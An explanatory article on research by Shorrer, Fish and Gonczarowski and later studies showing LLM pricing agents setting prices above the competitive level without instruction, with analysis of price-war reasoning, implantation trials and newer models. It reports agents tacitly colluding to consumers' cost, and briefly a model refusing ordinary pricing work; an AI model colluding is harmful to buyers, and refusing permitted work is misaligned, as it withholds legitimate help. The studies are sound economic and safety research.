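# Ran Shorrer's evidence that LLM pricing agents can collude without instruction

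## Who is Ran Shorrer, and how was the pricing experiment built?

Ran Shorrer is an economist at Pennsylvania State University who studies how programs built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, make economic decisions. The best-known result of this work comes from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), which put two LLM pricing agents in charge of competing firms in a simulated market. An LLM pricing agent is a program that uses a language model to set a firm's price each period, based on past market data and the agent's own notes. Although the agents were instructed only to pursue long-run profit, prices ended up above the competitive level. Economists call it autonomous algorithmic collusion when algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without any human having designed them to. They use the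 term whether or not anyone broke the law.

Shorrer came to the subject from market design, the part of economics that designs rules for markets and for allocation systems such as school admissions. Penn State's *Ran Shorrer* page lists degrees from the Hebrew University, a 2015 Harvard doctorate in business economics, and a current post as associate professor. The papers in EconPapers' *Details about Ran I. Shorrer* include one on redesigning the system that matches Israeli students to master's programmes in psychology, and *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* (2017), on applicants who misstate their preferences even though the system rewards honesty. Almost all the papers listed before 2024 in dblp's *Ran I. Shorrer* are on matching and market design, and the first LLM paper appears that year.

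The change of subject began at a 2023 meeting of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, according to the paper's acknowledgments, which thank the organisers for an environment that inspired the work. The meeting, *New Directions in Market Design*, covered topics from electricity to organ transplants and ended with a session on artificial intelligence. Shorrer attended, as did Yannai Gonczarowski, an earlier co-author who holds posts in economics and computer science at Harvard. The third author, Sara Fish, is at Harvard's engineering school and works on the overlap between economics and AI.

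### The market, and the temptation to undercut

The simulated market has two sellers. In each period both choose a price at the same moment, and customers then buy from one firm, from the other, or from neither. Demand follows a logit formula, a standard way of turning differences in price and quality into shares of customers. Firm 1 sells

q₁ = 100 × exp((a − p₁)/μ) ÷ [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

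units and earns a profit of

π₁ = (p₁ − c) × q₁.

The same formulas hold for Firm 2 with the prices swapped. The quality of each product, a, is set at 2 for both firms, and the appeal of buying nothing, a₀, is set at 0. The cost of making one unit, c, is 1. The parameter μ, set at 0.25, measures how different customers consider the two products; the closer it gets to zero, the more of the market the cheaper seller takes. The 100 only scales the quantities, because the researchers thought a language model would handle "80.4 units sold" more naturally than "0.804 units sold".

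Putting a few pairs of prices through the formulas shows the problem that the two firms face.

| Price of Firm 1 | Price of Firm 2 | Units sold (1 / 2) | Profit (1 / 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 47.1 / 47.1 | 22.3 / 22.3 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 36.5 / 36.5 | 33.75 / 33.75 |
| 1.60 | 1.925 | 67.8 / 18.5 | 40.7 / 17.1 |
| 1.60 | 1.60 | 45.4 / 45.4 | 27.2 / 27.2 |

The first row is the competitive, or Bertrand–Nash, price of about 1.47, at which neither firm can raise its profit for the period by changing only its own price. The second row is the joint monopoly price of about 1.92, which a single owner of both firms would choose. Each firm earns about 50% more at the monopoly price, but buyers pay more and the share of customers who buy nothing rises from about 6% to about 27%.

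Both firms prefer a price of 1.92, but it doesn't simply hold because each can earn even more by undercutting the other. If Firm 1 drops to 1.60 while Firm 2 stays at 1.92, Firm 1's profit rises from 33.75 to 40.7 and Firm 2's roughly halves. Firm 2 has the same incentive. In a market that opened for only one period, both would undercut and the price would fall to 1.47.

A price cut is less attractive when the firms compete repeatedly. Suppose Firm 2 responds to the cut by also charging 1.60. Firm 1 gained about 6.9 in the period when it cheated, but now loses about 6.5 in every period that the low prices last, so two periods of retaliation more than erase the gain. A firm that expects this response, and cares enough about later profits, has a selfish reason to keep its price high. The firms can sustain high prices without communicating, as long as they watch each other's prices and expect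 a cut to start a price war.

This is also why many economists refuse to call high prices alone collusion. A seller may charge too much because it expects rivals to retaliate against a price cut, or because it is bad at pricing and hasn't noticed that a cut would raise its profit. Fish and colleagues use the looser definition, which requires only high prices, but they also look for retaliation. The same distinction had already shaped the earlier study they build on.

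### What Q-learning showed, and why firms might not use it

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the same market with Q-learning, an older kind of AI that learns by trial and error and stores its estimates in a table. In their baseline version, a firm could charge any of 15 prices, and the program remembered only the two prices from the previous period. The table therefore had 225 rows, one for each pair of remembered prices, and 15 columns. Each of the 3,375 cells held an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After every period the program updated one cell, mixing the old estimate with the profit it had just earned and the discounted value of the best option in the next situation. It began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted towards those with the highest estimates.

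The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. Across a wide range of settings, they captured between 70% and 90% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers waited until learning had finished and then forced one program to cut its price for one period. The other program cut its price in response, and both prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lost money for the firm that made it. When the researchers gave the programs no memory, which made retaliation impossible, nearly all of the extra profit disappeared. It shrank to 16% when they made the programs give future profits much less weight. Bad pricing would not produce this pattern, which looks like collusion in the strict sense.

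The problem was that the programs learned slowly. At the middle of the grid, they needed 850,000 periods on average to settle down, or about eight years if a period lasts five minutes. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares the roughly one million steps with data in which prices change about once an hour, a pace at which a million steps would take more than a century. Calvano and colleagues point out in their defence that prices start to rise long before learning ends. But den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, who analysed the algorithm in *Artificial Collusion*, concluded that it can learn collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's goals.

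A firm could try training the program in a simulation before using it. Calvano and colleagues tested something close to this by pairing trained programs with new partners. The share of the extra profit that the programs captured fell from 85% to about 20%, because each had learned to coordinate with one particular rival. The share then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, so the advance training helped. But the original training took several hundred thousand periods, so the recovery could still take tens of thousands.

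The evidence is more mixed on the other standard objection, that a competitor could exploit a Q-learning program. Calvano and colleagues calculated that even a very clever opponent could gain little by exploiting a fully trained program, but they left open what happens while the program is still learning. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the field, describes an experiment in which a faster learner based on a neural network exploited plain Q-learning, and no collusion emerged. A firm running Q-learning on live customers would have to worry about being exploited during the learning period. That risk may help explain why the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence of Q-learning in widespread use for real pricing.

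By 2023 there was a proof of concept for algorithmic collusion, and a decent argument that it would not carry over to real markets. Fish and colleagues asked whether LLMs undo that argument. An LLM is already trained on an enormous body of text, so a firm can give it a pricing task in plain English on the first day, without a practice run of several hundred thousand periods. It also copes with a wide range of situations, which ought to make it harder to fool than a Q-learning table trained on one market and one rival. The first point is plainly right. The second is more of a presumption, since the paper tests LLM agents only against other LLM agents and never against a program built to exploit them. LLMs are also not the only way round the speed problem. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* finds that a more advanced class of learning algorithms can, in some runs, reach collusive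 prices far sooner than Q-learning did.

### One period of the experiment

A run lasts 300 periods. In each period, the software queries the language model separately for each firm. The model keeps no memory between queries, so the prompt is its only source of information about the run.

That text opens with the prompt prefix, a short statement of the task. The agent's top priority is to set prices that "maximize the user's profit in the long run". The main experiment used two versions of the prefix, P1 and P2, which differ only in their last few lines. The rest of the prompt stayed the same.

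The prompt then tells the agent what a unit costs to make and gives a price that no customer would exceed. This ceiling is meant to keep the model from setting absurdly high prices. When the cost is $1, the ceiling is $4.51, more than twice the joint monopoly price, so it does little to steer the agent towards any particular answer. The researchers also ran the market with all costs and prices multiplied by 1, 3.2 or 10, in case a language model treats a two-dollar product differently from a twenty-dollar one. They divided the results by the same number afterwards.

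Then the prompt shows the contents of two files, PLANS and INSIGHTS, which the model wrote in the previous period and which serve as its memory. PLANS is for pricing strategies to try next, and INSIGHTS is for lessons so far. The last part of the prompt is the market record for up to 100 past periods, which lists both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profit. The agent never receives the demand formula or its rival's sales figures.

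The model's reply follows a fixed template. It writes its observations, then new text to replace the contents of both files, and finally a price. The software uses the two prices to calculate demand and profit, adds the results to each agent's record and starts the next period.

One of the paper's sample prompts comes from the tenth period of a run. The prefix in that run was neither P1 nor P2, and it also told the agent to pay careful attention to the competitor. The agent opened at 1.50 against a rival at 3.75, sold 88 units and made a profit of 44. Both prices then varied a good deal, and by the ninth period each firm was charging 1.80 and earning 32.66, close to the monopoly profit. In its PLANS file, the agent proposed to stay 25 to 50 cents below the competitor and "coast for a few rounds" to gather data, and it did not mention cooperation.

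The design rules out several simple explanations for collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices. The prompt contained no suggestion to collude, to retaliate against a low price or to avoid a price war, and no indication that the competitor was a computer program or ran on the same model. The researchers also made sure that the model's developer excluded their queries from later training, because such training might have carried information from one agent or run to another. The main design does not rule out the possibility that the agents' similarity helped them coordinate. Both ran on the same model with the same instructions, and Calvano and colleagues had already wondered whether programs of the same type coordinate more easily.

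### Choosing a model that can price

Before giving the agents a rival, the researchers checked that a language model could find the best price as the only seller. If it could not, high prices in a market with two sellers might reflect incompetence rather than collusion. Calvano and colleagues looked for punishment to rule out the same explanation.

The test used one seller, the same kind of prompt and five models that were current at the end of 2023. Each model got three runs of 300 periods. A run succeeded if prices in the last 100 periods, excluding the highest and lowest tenth, were within 5% of the price that maximizes a lone seller's profit. That price is about 1.80 by the formulas above. It is a little below the joint monopoly price because a lone seller has no second product that would gain sales when it charges more for the first.

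OpenAI's GPT-4 succeeded in all three of its runs. It got near the best price within 100 periods, and over the remaining 200 it earned at least 99% of the maximum profit in 96% of periods. None of the other four models succeeded in any run. Claude Instant settled on a stable but wrong price every time, and GPT-3.5 settled only once, also at a wrong price. Llama 2 Chat 13B could not keep to the reply template. Claude 2.1 refused to continue within six periods in two of its three runs, in one case on the ground that pricing advice might "take advantage of consumers".

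In early attempts from 2023, even GPT-4 sometimes failed to return a price. Slides by Fish, Shorrer and Gonczarowski (2025), for a talk with the same title as the paper, show the model giving the letter C instead or inventing an error message. In the final version, the software repeated any query that came back in the wrong format, up to ten times, though this was seldom necessary with GPT-4.

Three runs per model is a small sample, but a later experiment supports the result for GPT-4. It included 12 more single-seller runs with the standard agent, and all 12 reached the monopoly price. The experiment was designed to test whether the agent's two notes files, PLANS and INSIGHTS, mattered. In some runs the software wiped one or both files after every period. The prompt still asked the model to write them, so that it had the same room to reason before choosing a price. The agent reached the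 monopoly price in all 12 runs with INSIGHTS wiped, 11 of 12 with PLANS wiped, and 6 of 12 with both wiped.

The agent evidently needs at least one of the two files to perform reliably, even when the prompt supplies the last 100 periods of prices and profits. It priced better when it could also read its own interpretation of that record from the previous period. This gave the researchers a reason to keep the files in the design. The files also recorded in ordinary English what each agent planned to do next in each period, which a table of Q-values does not.

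## How high did prices go, and why did the wording of the prompt matter?

When GPT-4 set both firms' prices, they ended up above the competitive level with either prompt. In December 2023 and January 2024, Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with P1 and 21 times with P2, using GPT-4 version 0613. They measured the results over the last 50 periods of each 300-period run. P2 led to an average price of 1.689, about halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the joint monopoly price of 1.92. Each firm earned 28.6 per period on average, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price and 33.75 at the monopoly price.

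P1 led to higher prices still. In some runs they passed the joint monopoly level, above which even a cartel would earn less, yet the firms' combined profit stayed close to the maximum. Under the demand formula, if both firms charge 2.00, each earns 33.3 per period, only about 1% less than at the joint monopoly price of 1.92. Customers fare worse, since a third of them buy nothing, up from 27%.

Chance alone would almost never produce a price gap as large as the one between P1 and P2 (p < 0.00001). The evidence for the gap in total profit is weaker (p < 0.05).

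### What the two prompts stressed

Both prompts tell the agent to explore many pricing strategies. P1 then repeats the profit goal and adds that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 instead allows risky or aggressive experiments to gather data, and includes the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". It also tells the agent to settle on a strategy only when it is confident nothing else earns more.

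The prompts differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which phrase mattered, though the remark about undercutting is the obvious candidate. Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents, with no market record and empty notes, whether pricing below the competitor would typically sell more. Agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20. The agents probably knew this without the remark, and P2 seems to have changed how much weight they gave it.

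The researchers found a similar effect in auctions. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same amount to both, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Competition should push bids almost to the item's value, leaving the winner with little profit. One prompt included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments and therefore more profit for the winner. The other included a reminder that higher bids are more likely to win. Both statements are true, and the rest of the instructions were nearly identical. Agents reminded about lower payments bid well below the competitive level and made a profit of 0.115 of the item's value, compared with 0.006 for agents reminded about winning. The wording determined whether the agents did anything resembling collusion, whereas in the pricing market it changed how far prices rose.

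The difference between P1 and P2 carried over to another model, but the finding that both prompts lead to high prices did not. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, reran the market with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, and kept the original prompts. P1 again produced higher prices and profits than P2, but only about 5% of P1 runs ended above the joint monopoly price. P2 prices averaged less than the competitive price, and just 29% of P2 runs ended above it.

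### Impatient agents and mismatched prompts

If the prospect of retaliation keeps prices up, agents that care less about later profits should charge less. Theory predicts this for fully rational firms, and experimenters have seen it with human subjects and Q-learning programs. Fish and colleagues tested it on GPT-4 with P3, a version of P2 that told the agent to prefer earlier profits to later ones. The average price was 1.685, practically the same as with P2.

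That makes the high prices look robust, but it counts slightly against an explanation based on retaliation. The instruction in P3 was mild, though, because it did not specify how strong the preference for earlier profit should be. Someone who discounts the future by 1% a year prefers earlier profit but still has good reason to avoid a price war that starts next week.

Prices also stayed high when demand shifted randomly and when one firm had the better product, although in the second case the gap between P1 and P2 was only marginally significant.

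In another variation, one firm's agent used P1 and the other's used P2, again for 21 runs. Both firms' prices and profits were above the competitive level. The P1 agent charged more than the P2 agent but earned less, and its price was lower than when two P1 agents competed.

A firm should choose P2 only if it would earn more with P2 than with P1, and earning more than its rival doesn't establish that. If the rival uses P1, the firm has to compare P2's profit in the mixed market with the near-monopoly profit that two P1 agents make. If the rival uses P2, it has to compare P1's profit in the mixed market with the 28.6 that two P2 agents make. The paper plots the profits from the mixed runs without stating their averages, and fairly small differences would change which prompt is better for the firm.

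Suppose, for illustration, that the P1 agent charged 1.75 and the P2 agent 1.65. By the demand formula, the P2 agent would earn 33.9 and the P1 agent 26.2. P2 would then be the better choice whichever prompt the rival used, though only barely if the rival used P1. If both prices were 0.05 lower, the P2 agent would still earn much more than its rival, 32.1 to 25.1, but its owner would have done better by also using P1 and sharing close to the full monopoly profit.

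If P2 does earn a firm more against both kinds of rival, firms face the same dilemma in choosing a prompt as in choosing a price. Each would pick P2, although both would earn more if they both used P1. Prices would then fall to about 1.69, still well above 1.47.

### Were the agents avoiding a price war?

The agents may have failed to notice that cutting their price would raise their profit, which is easier to believe for P2 than for P1. When a rival charges 1.69, the best reply for a single period is about 1.57, which earns only 5% more than matching the rival. An agent could easily miss a gain that small while the rival's price is changing. When a rival charges 1.92, the best reply is about 1.66, which earns 22% more. GPT-4 had priced well as a lone seller, so it would be surprising if it kept missing a gain of that size, although a rival whose price changes makes the problem harder.

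Fish and colleagues looked for the reason in the agents' PLANS files, which they split into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 of these mention a price war. The researchers sorted them with an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared these lists with those of reference sentences such as "Avoid a price war" and "Start a price war", and 221 of the 239 were closer to avoiding one. About 60% of those came from runs with P1.

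A language model's stated reasons can have little to do with what it does next, so the researchers also tested whether the plans affected prices, using a method they called implantation. They reset a finished run to an early period and replaced the agent's PLANS file with a sentence about avoiding price wars, such as one telling it to "avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war". They then emptied its INSIGHTS file and asked for a new price. Over 3,024 trials, the new price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run, which the paper puts at about 5% of the monopoly markup, the gap between the monopoly price and cost. In another 4,032 trials, the researchers implanted plans to undercut the competitor, and prices fell by 0.038.

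Emptying the INSIGHTS file complicates this, since an agent that has lost its notes on past lessons might change its price for that reason alone. Fish and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to the undercutting trials, in which they emptied the same file at the same points in the same runs and saw prices move the other way. That is a good answer, because losing the file can't explain a difference of nearly 0.08 between the two sets of trials, although it could explain part of the change in either set.

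The content of the implanted sentence is a bigger problem, because advice against drastic price drops would probably keep the price up even if it didn't mention a price war. The trials are convincing evidence that the agents act on their plans, but much weaker evidence that they do so because they expect retaliation.

Sentences about avoiding a price war are also very rare, appearing in fewer than one in a hundred of the 25,200 plans that the 42 runs produced, two in each period. Fish and colleagues reply that P1 agents lean towards avoiding price wars without writing it down. They note that the implanted warning raised prices by 0.058 in P2 runs but only 0.020 in P1 runs, as if the P1 agents needed it less. The undercutting plans had a larger effect under P1, where they lowered prices by 0.050, than under P2, where they lowered them by 0.025. But if P1 prices were already higher at that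 stage, they had less room to rise and more room to fall, which could also explain these differences.

The researchers also sorted all 88,419 sentences into 20 groups by meaning. The group most typical of P2 was about continuing to undercut the competitor, and the group most typical of P1 was about keeping prices within a profitable range. This fits the higher prices under P1. But an agent can stick to prices that have been profitable without reasoning about how its rival would respond.

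Later studies found more talk of this kind. In Garra's DeepSeek runs, 1,610 sentences mentioned price wars. Of the sentences closer to avoiding a price war, 73.5% came from P1. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, built agents on the same design and counted a wider range of remarks about the opponent, including plans to hold a high price and to avoid price wars. At least one such remark appeared in 94% of the agents' notes. The agents sometimes rejected a profitable undercut, saying the rival might charge less later. Bichler and colleagues caution that such notes may be incomplete or misleading as explanations.

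Even if the agents are responding to an expected price war, the measured effect is modest. The implanted warning raised a P2 agent's price by 0.058, while P2 prices ended about 0.22 above the competitive level. The trials also measured a single price between periods 2 and 13, whereas the main result concerns periods 251 to 300. Fish and colleagues claim only that concern about price wars explains part of the high prices, and this evidence supports little more than that.

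### How strongly did the agents answer a price cut?

Retaliation ought to be visible in the prices themselves. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price depended on both firms' prices one period earlier:

price now = constant + γ × own previous price + δ × rival's previous price + error

Each firm in each run has its own constant, and the data come from periods 101 to 300. A positive δ means an agent tends to lower its price after its rival does. A larger γ means the change lasts longer. The table shows the estimates and what they imply if the rival cuts its price by 0.10 for one period and then restores it.

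| Agents | γ (own price) | δ (rival's price) | First reply to the cut | Total over later periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, P1 (Fish and colleagues) | 0.484 | 0.103 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| GPT-4, P2 (Fish and colleagues) | 0.280 | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, P1 (Garra) | 0.919 | 0.077 | 0.008 | 0.095 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, P2 (Garra) | 0.829 | 0.165 | 0.017 | 0.096 |

For GPT-4 under P1, the first reply is 0.103 × 0.10, or about 0.010. In each later period, 48.4% of the previous period's amount remains, so the second is about 0.005. The whole series adds up to 0.010 ÷ (1 − 0.484), or about 0.020.

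Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, and note that it is steeper under the prompt with higher prices. The response is in the right direction for punishment, but it seems too small to deter price cuts. Suppose both firms charge the joint monopoly price and one cuts its price by 0.10 for a single period. It gains about 4.3 in profit, then loses about 1.0 in total from the other firm's average response. Even a permanent cut would be profitable, because the other firm's price would end up only 0.02 lower. This comparison is inferred from the paper's estimates, not reported in it, but it makes the regression weak evidence that punishment was keeping prices high.

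Two things weaken this inference. An average over ordinary price movements could hide a sharp response to large cuts, which a forced cut like the one in the Q-learning study would reveal. Also, a firm holds back because it expects retaliation, and if it does hold back, the retaliation may never happen. For this reason, Fish and colleagues give more weight to the agents' apparent expectations than to the observed replies. The case for deterrence therefore rests mostly on the plans and the implantation trials, which have the problems described above.

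The DeepSeek estimates further weaken the link between punishment and high prices. The agents' first response to a rival's price cut was stronger under P2, the prompt with lower prices, which reverses the GPT-4 pattern. Each agent's own price was so persistent that its small responses eventually added up to nearly the whole cut under both prompts. Those totals are sensitive to small errors in γ, and Garra warns that the agents may have settled down before the measured periods began. Still, under P2, agents that eventually matched nearly all of a rival's cut kept charging less than the competitive price.

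An LLM agent can also be slow to respond when a rival undercuts it. Bichler and colleagues tested an agent modelled on the original design against a learning program that could calculate what every possible price would have earned, in a market where the cheaper seller took all the customers. The program stayed just below the agent's high price, which the agent took about 200 periods to abandon. Over 300 periods, the program collected 71% of the two firms' combined profit. A firm whose agent punished undercutting promptly would have lost less.

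High prices don't require threats. Bichler and colleagues also tested UCB, a simple learning rule that estimates the profit from each price and adds a bonus for prices it has tried less often. In the same market, where the cheaper seller makes every sale, two UCB programs were still near the highest allowed price after ten million periods. Each program learned only from its own profit and didn't take the other's price into account, so the high prices couldn't have depended on the threat of a price war. But most of the other standard learning programs in the study ended up near the competitive price.

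An earlier version of the GPT-4 paper contains a similar hint. Fish and colleagues set P1 and P2 agents against a Q-learning program that was still choosing its prices almost at random over the 300 periods. Both kinds of agent charged more than the competitive price, and the P1 agents again charged more than the P2 agents. A rival pricing at random can't reward an agent for keeping its price high or punish it for a price cut, so the gap between the prompts evidently didn't depend on actual retaliation. The agents might still have expected the program to respond to their prices.

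The agents' information about their rival does seem to matter. Bichler and colleagues copied the original agent and market, then changed one feature at a time. Prices stayed high when the agent had to choose from a fixed list of prices, or give a probability for each price on the list. Prices fell most when the researchers hid the rival's price and when they replaced the period-by-period record with a summary, but each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely between runs. An agent that can't see its rival's price has no direct way to punish a price cut, but it also can't copy a high price, so the result fits both punishment and copying as explanations for the high prices.

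## How do newer models behave, in this market and in other economic tasks?

In February 2026, two years after the GPT-4 runs, Fish and colleagues repeated part of the main experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. They set it to "high" reasoning effort, which lets it reason at length before answering, and ran the market 21 times with P1. Prices again ended up above the competitive level.

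Over the last 50 periods, the average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a joint monopoly price of 1.92. Each firm earned an average of 27.19 per period, with a median of 29.19. Fish and colleagues describe both averages as about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. That description fits the average profit, which was 43% of the way up, but the average price was 70% of the way up.

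The average profit is lower than the average price would suggest. If both firms had charged 1.79 in every run, each would have earned about 32.5 by the demand formula. Even a mixture of fully competitive and perfect monopoly runs with the same average price would have earned each firm about 30. So in some runs the firms probably set prices far above the joint monopoly level or far apart from each other. A few runs with very high prices would also explain why the average price is above the median price while the average profit is below the median profit. Such runs hurt buyers but benefit the sellers little, so they look more like bad pricing than successful collusion. GPT-4 agents with the same prompt earned close to the full monopoly profit, so the more capable model was, if anything, worse at colluding.

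The rerun left out P2, so it can't show whether the prompt's wording still matters as much. It also used the prompt more likely to produce high prices, and Garra's DeepSeek runs had already shown that P2 doesn't always produce them.

### Impatient agents and extra sellers

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) changed more than the model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They kept the same demand formula but built their agents on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fairly small open model. Each prompt included a discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later profit counts. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of the lowest one for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. They ran each version of the market ten times.

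Two patient agents, with a discount factor of 0.95, settled at an average price of 1.80 after about 195 rounds. That count includes the 100 stable rounds, so their prices had converged by about round 95. Two agents with a discount factor of 0, meaning that only the current round's profit counted, settled at 1.47, almost exactly the competitive price.

In the GPT-4 experiments, a mild instruction to prefer earlier profit had no visible effect, but with this precise and extreme instruction, the extra profit disappeared. The patient agents' high prices are also less likely to be due to incompetence, since the same model found the competitive price when only immediate profit counted. But "discount factor" is a textbook term, and a model trained on economics textbooks may be reproducing what they say patient and impatient firms are supposed to do.

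A smaller check with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, gave a similar result but is harder to interpret. Two patient agents charged 2.31 and two impatient ones charged 1.05, so the agents responded to the instruction about patience, but neither pair priced well. By the demand formula, each firm earns about 23.9 at a price of 2.31, barely more than the 22.3 it would earn at the competitive price, because so many customers leave. At 1.05, each firm earns only about a tenth of the competitive profit, and an agent that cared only about the current round should have charged much more. The model may have applied the textbook result for identical products, in which competition drives the price down to cost.

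Some differences between the sellers also lowered prices in the DeepSeek runs. The average price was 1.62 when a patient agent faced an impatient one, and 1.58 when both were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices. Pairing the model with a smaller version of itself barely changed the price, at 1.78, though the agents took 458 rounds to settle.

Keppo and colleagues also added sellers and concluded that this breaks up collusion. They calculated their percentages for every market using the two-seller competitive price of 1.47, but as sellers join, the competitive price falls and the joint monopoly price rises. The table shows both prices recalculated from the demand formula.

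| Sellers | Competitive price | Joint monopoly price | Agents' price | Share of the price gap | Rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 73% | 195 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 42% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 26% | over 1,000 |

Three agents charged 2.00, almost exactly the joint monopoly price, though they may have chosen it because it is a round number. With four sellers, prices were lower and took much longer to settle. With five, prices never counted as settled because they stayed more than 5% apart through all 1,000 rounds. The 1.51 in the last row is the average of the lowest price in the final round, and it is still about 15% above the five-seller competitive price. Adding sellers therefore weakened the agents' ability to keep prices high but did not make the market competitive.

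### Different companies' models in one market

Four sellers didn't always have this much trouble. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested four agents in the same kind of market, using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The prompt was a shortened version of P1, and each agent saw only the last 20 periods. Lee ran each mix of models 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The table shows the single-model markets and some of the mixed ones. Extra profit is 0% at the competitive level and 100% at the joint monopoly level. A run counts as settled if prices barely changed in the last 50 periods.

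| Models running the four firms | Extra profit captured | Average price | Settled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
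| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The Claude agents typically agreed on a price within 10 to 15 periods, so having four sellers in a market does not by itself prevent collusion. In most of the GPT runs, prices drifted far above the monopoly level and the firms lost their customers, so the result would look competitive to anyone who checked only profit. Similarly, in four of the Gemini runs, the agents all opened at 3.00 and stayed there, earning less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, they called this a stable cooperative equilibrium.

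Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. Firms captured 31% of the extra profit across all the mixed markets and 40% in the single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one of each model was less collusive than the average single-model market, and this result held in both batches of data. The evidence for the individual two-model markets is weaker, since none of those effects is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

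Lee's data also bear on why prices stay high. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, the midpoint of the allowed range. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stopped falling. After that, a Gemini agent newly undercut by a rival lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and a Claude agent 18% of the time. High prices lasted with little punishment for undercutting, and the agents that undercut kept their gains. In the markets split between Gemini and DeepSeek, the DeepSeek firms charged about six cents less and earned noticeably more.

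Talk of price wars did not go with high prices either. The term appeared in 53% of the DeepSeek agents' notes and only 4% of the Claude agents', though Claude markets were far more collusive. Agents may mention price wars because they are in one, so this doesn't rule out fear of retaliation as a cause of high prices. But an agent that starts with a high price, follows the market down for a while and then stops adjusting could produce much the same prices without that fear.

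Prices can also depend on how a firm connects the model to its market. Bichler and colleagues compared two designs. In the original, the model sets a new price every period from a raw record of recent periods. In a cheaper version, the model gets a summary every 25 periods and gives a probability for each possible price, and software draws prices from those probabilities until the next update. In their market where the lower-priced seller makes every sale, agents on the original design kept prices high when they faced each other, whereas those updated every 25 periods drifted towards the competitive level. A firm that cut its computing bill this way might lower its prices without meaning to.

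In the original experiment and in Keppo and Lee's tests, agents could communicate only through prices. In 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run simulated vending businesses, published an experiment in which the agents had other channels. Fish and colleagues report that the models used those channels to collude.

### How well can models learn an unfamiliar market?

Several of these results leave it unclear whether an agent was colluding or just pricing badly. *EconEvals* (2026), Shorrer's follow-up work with Fish, Shephard, Gonczarowski and one other researcher, measures ability and tendency separately. Its benchmarks measure how well a model does a task with a right answer, and its "litmus tests" measure what a model does when the model's goals conflict and no answer is objectively correct.

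The benchmarks cover three business tasks, each lasting 100 periods, and the agent has to learn how the environment works by trial and error. In procurement, it buys bundles of products on a fixed budget without knowing how useful each product is. In pricing, it is the only seller of up to ten products, and demand shifts over time in a pattern it has to detect. In scheduling, it assigns workers to tasks without knowing which tasks the workers prefer or which workers suit each task.

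The scheduling task comes from matching theory, Shorrer's original field. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer Task 1 to Task 2, and Ana is better suited to Task 1 than Ben is. Without this information, the agent gives Task 1 to Ben. This match is unstable because Ana prefers Task 1 to her own task and would do it better than Ben. The software reports the conflict as "Ana, Task 1". From this the agent can infer both Ana's preference and her better fit, so it swaps the two workers. Ben would still prefer Task 1, but Ana suits it better, so the new match is stable.

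The hard level has 50 workers and 50 tasks, and resolving one conflict can create others. Each attempt returns up to five conflicts chosen at random. Each conflict reveals two comparisons, so 100 attempts can directly reveal at most 1,000 of the 122,500 comparisons in the full set of rankings. The agent has to combine what it learns, for example by inferring that a worker who prefers Task 3 to Task 8 and Task 8 to Task 5 also prefers Task 3 to Task 5. The final match scores 100 if it is stable and 0 if it has as many conflicts as a random match has on average.

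GPT-4o scored 3 at this level and GPT-5 scored 90. The weaker models tended to propose matches that repeated conflicts they had already seen. GPT-4.1 wrote about preferences in 73.5% of its notes, about the same share as GPT-5, yet scored only 11. GPT-5 pieced together longer rankings. Its longest lists averaged 3.3 items, compared with 1.9 for GPT-4.1, by a rough measure based on samples of the notes.

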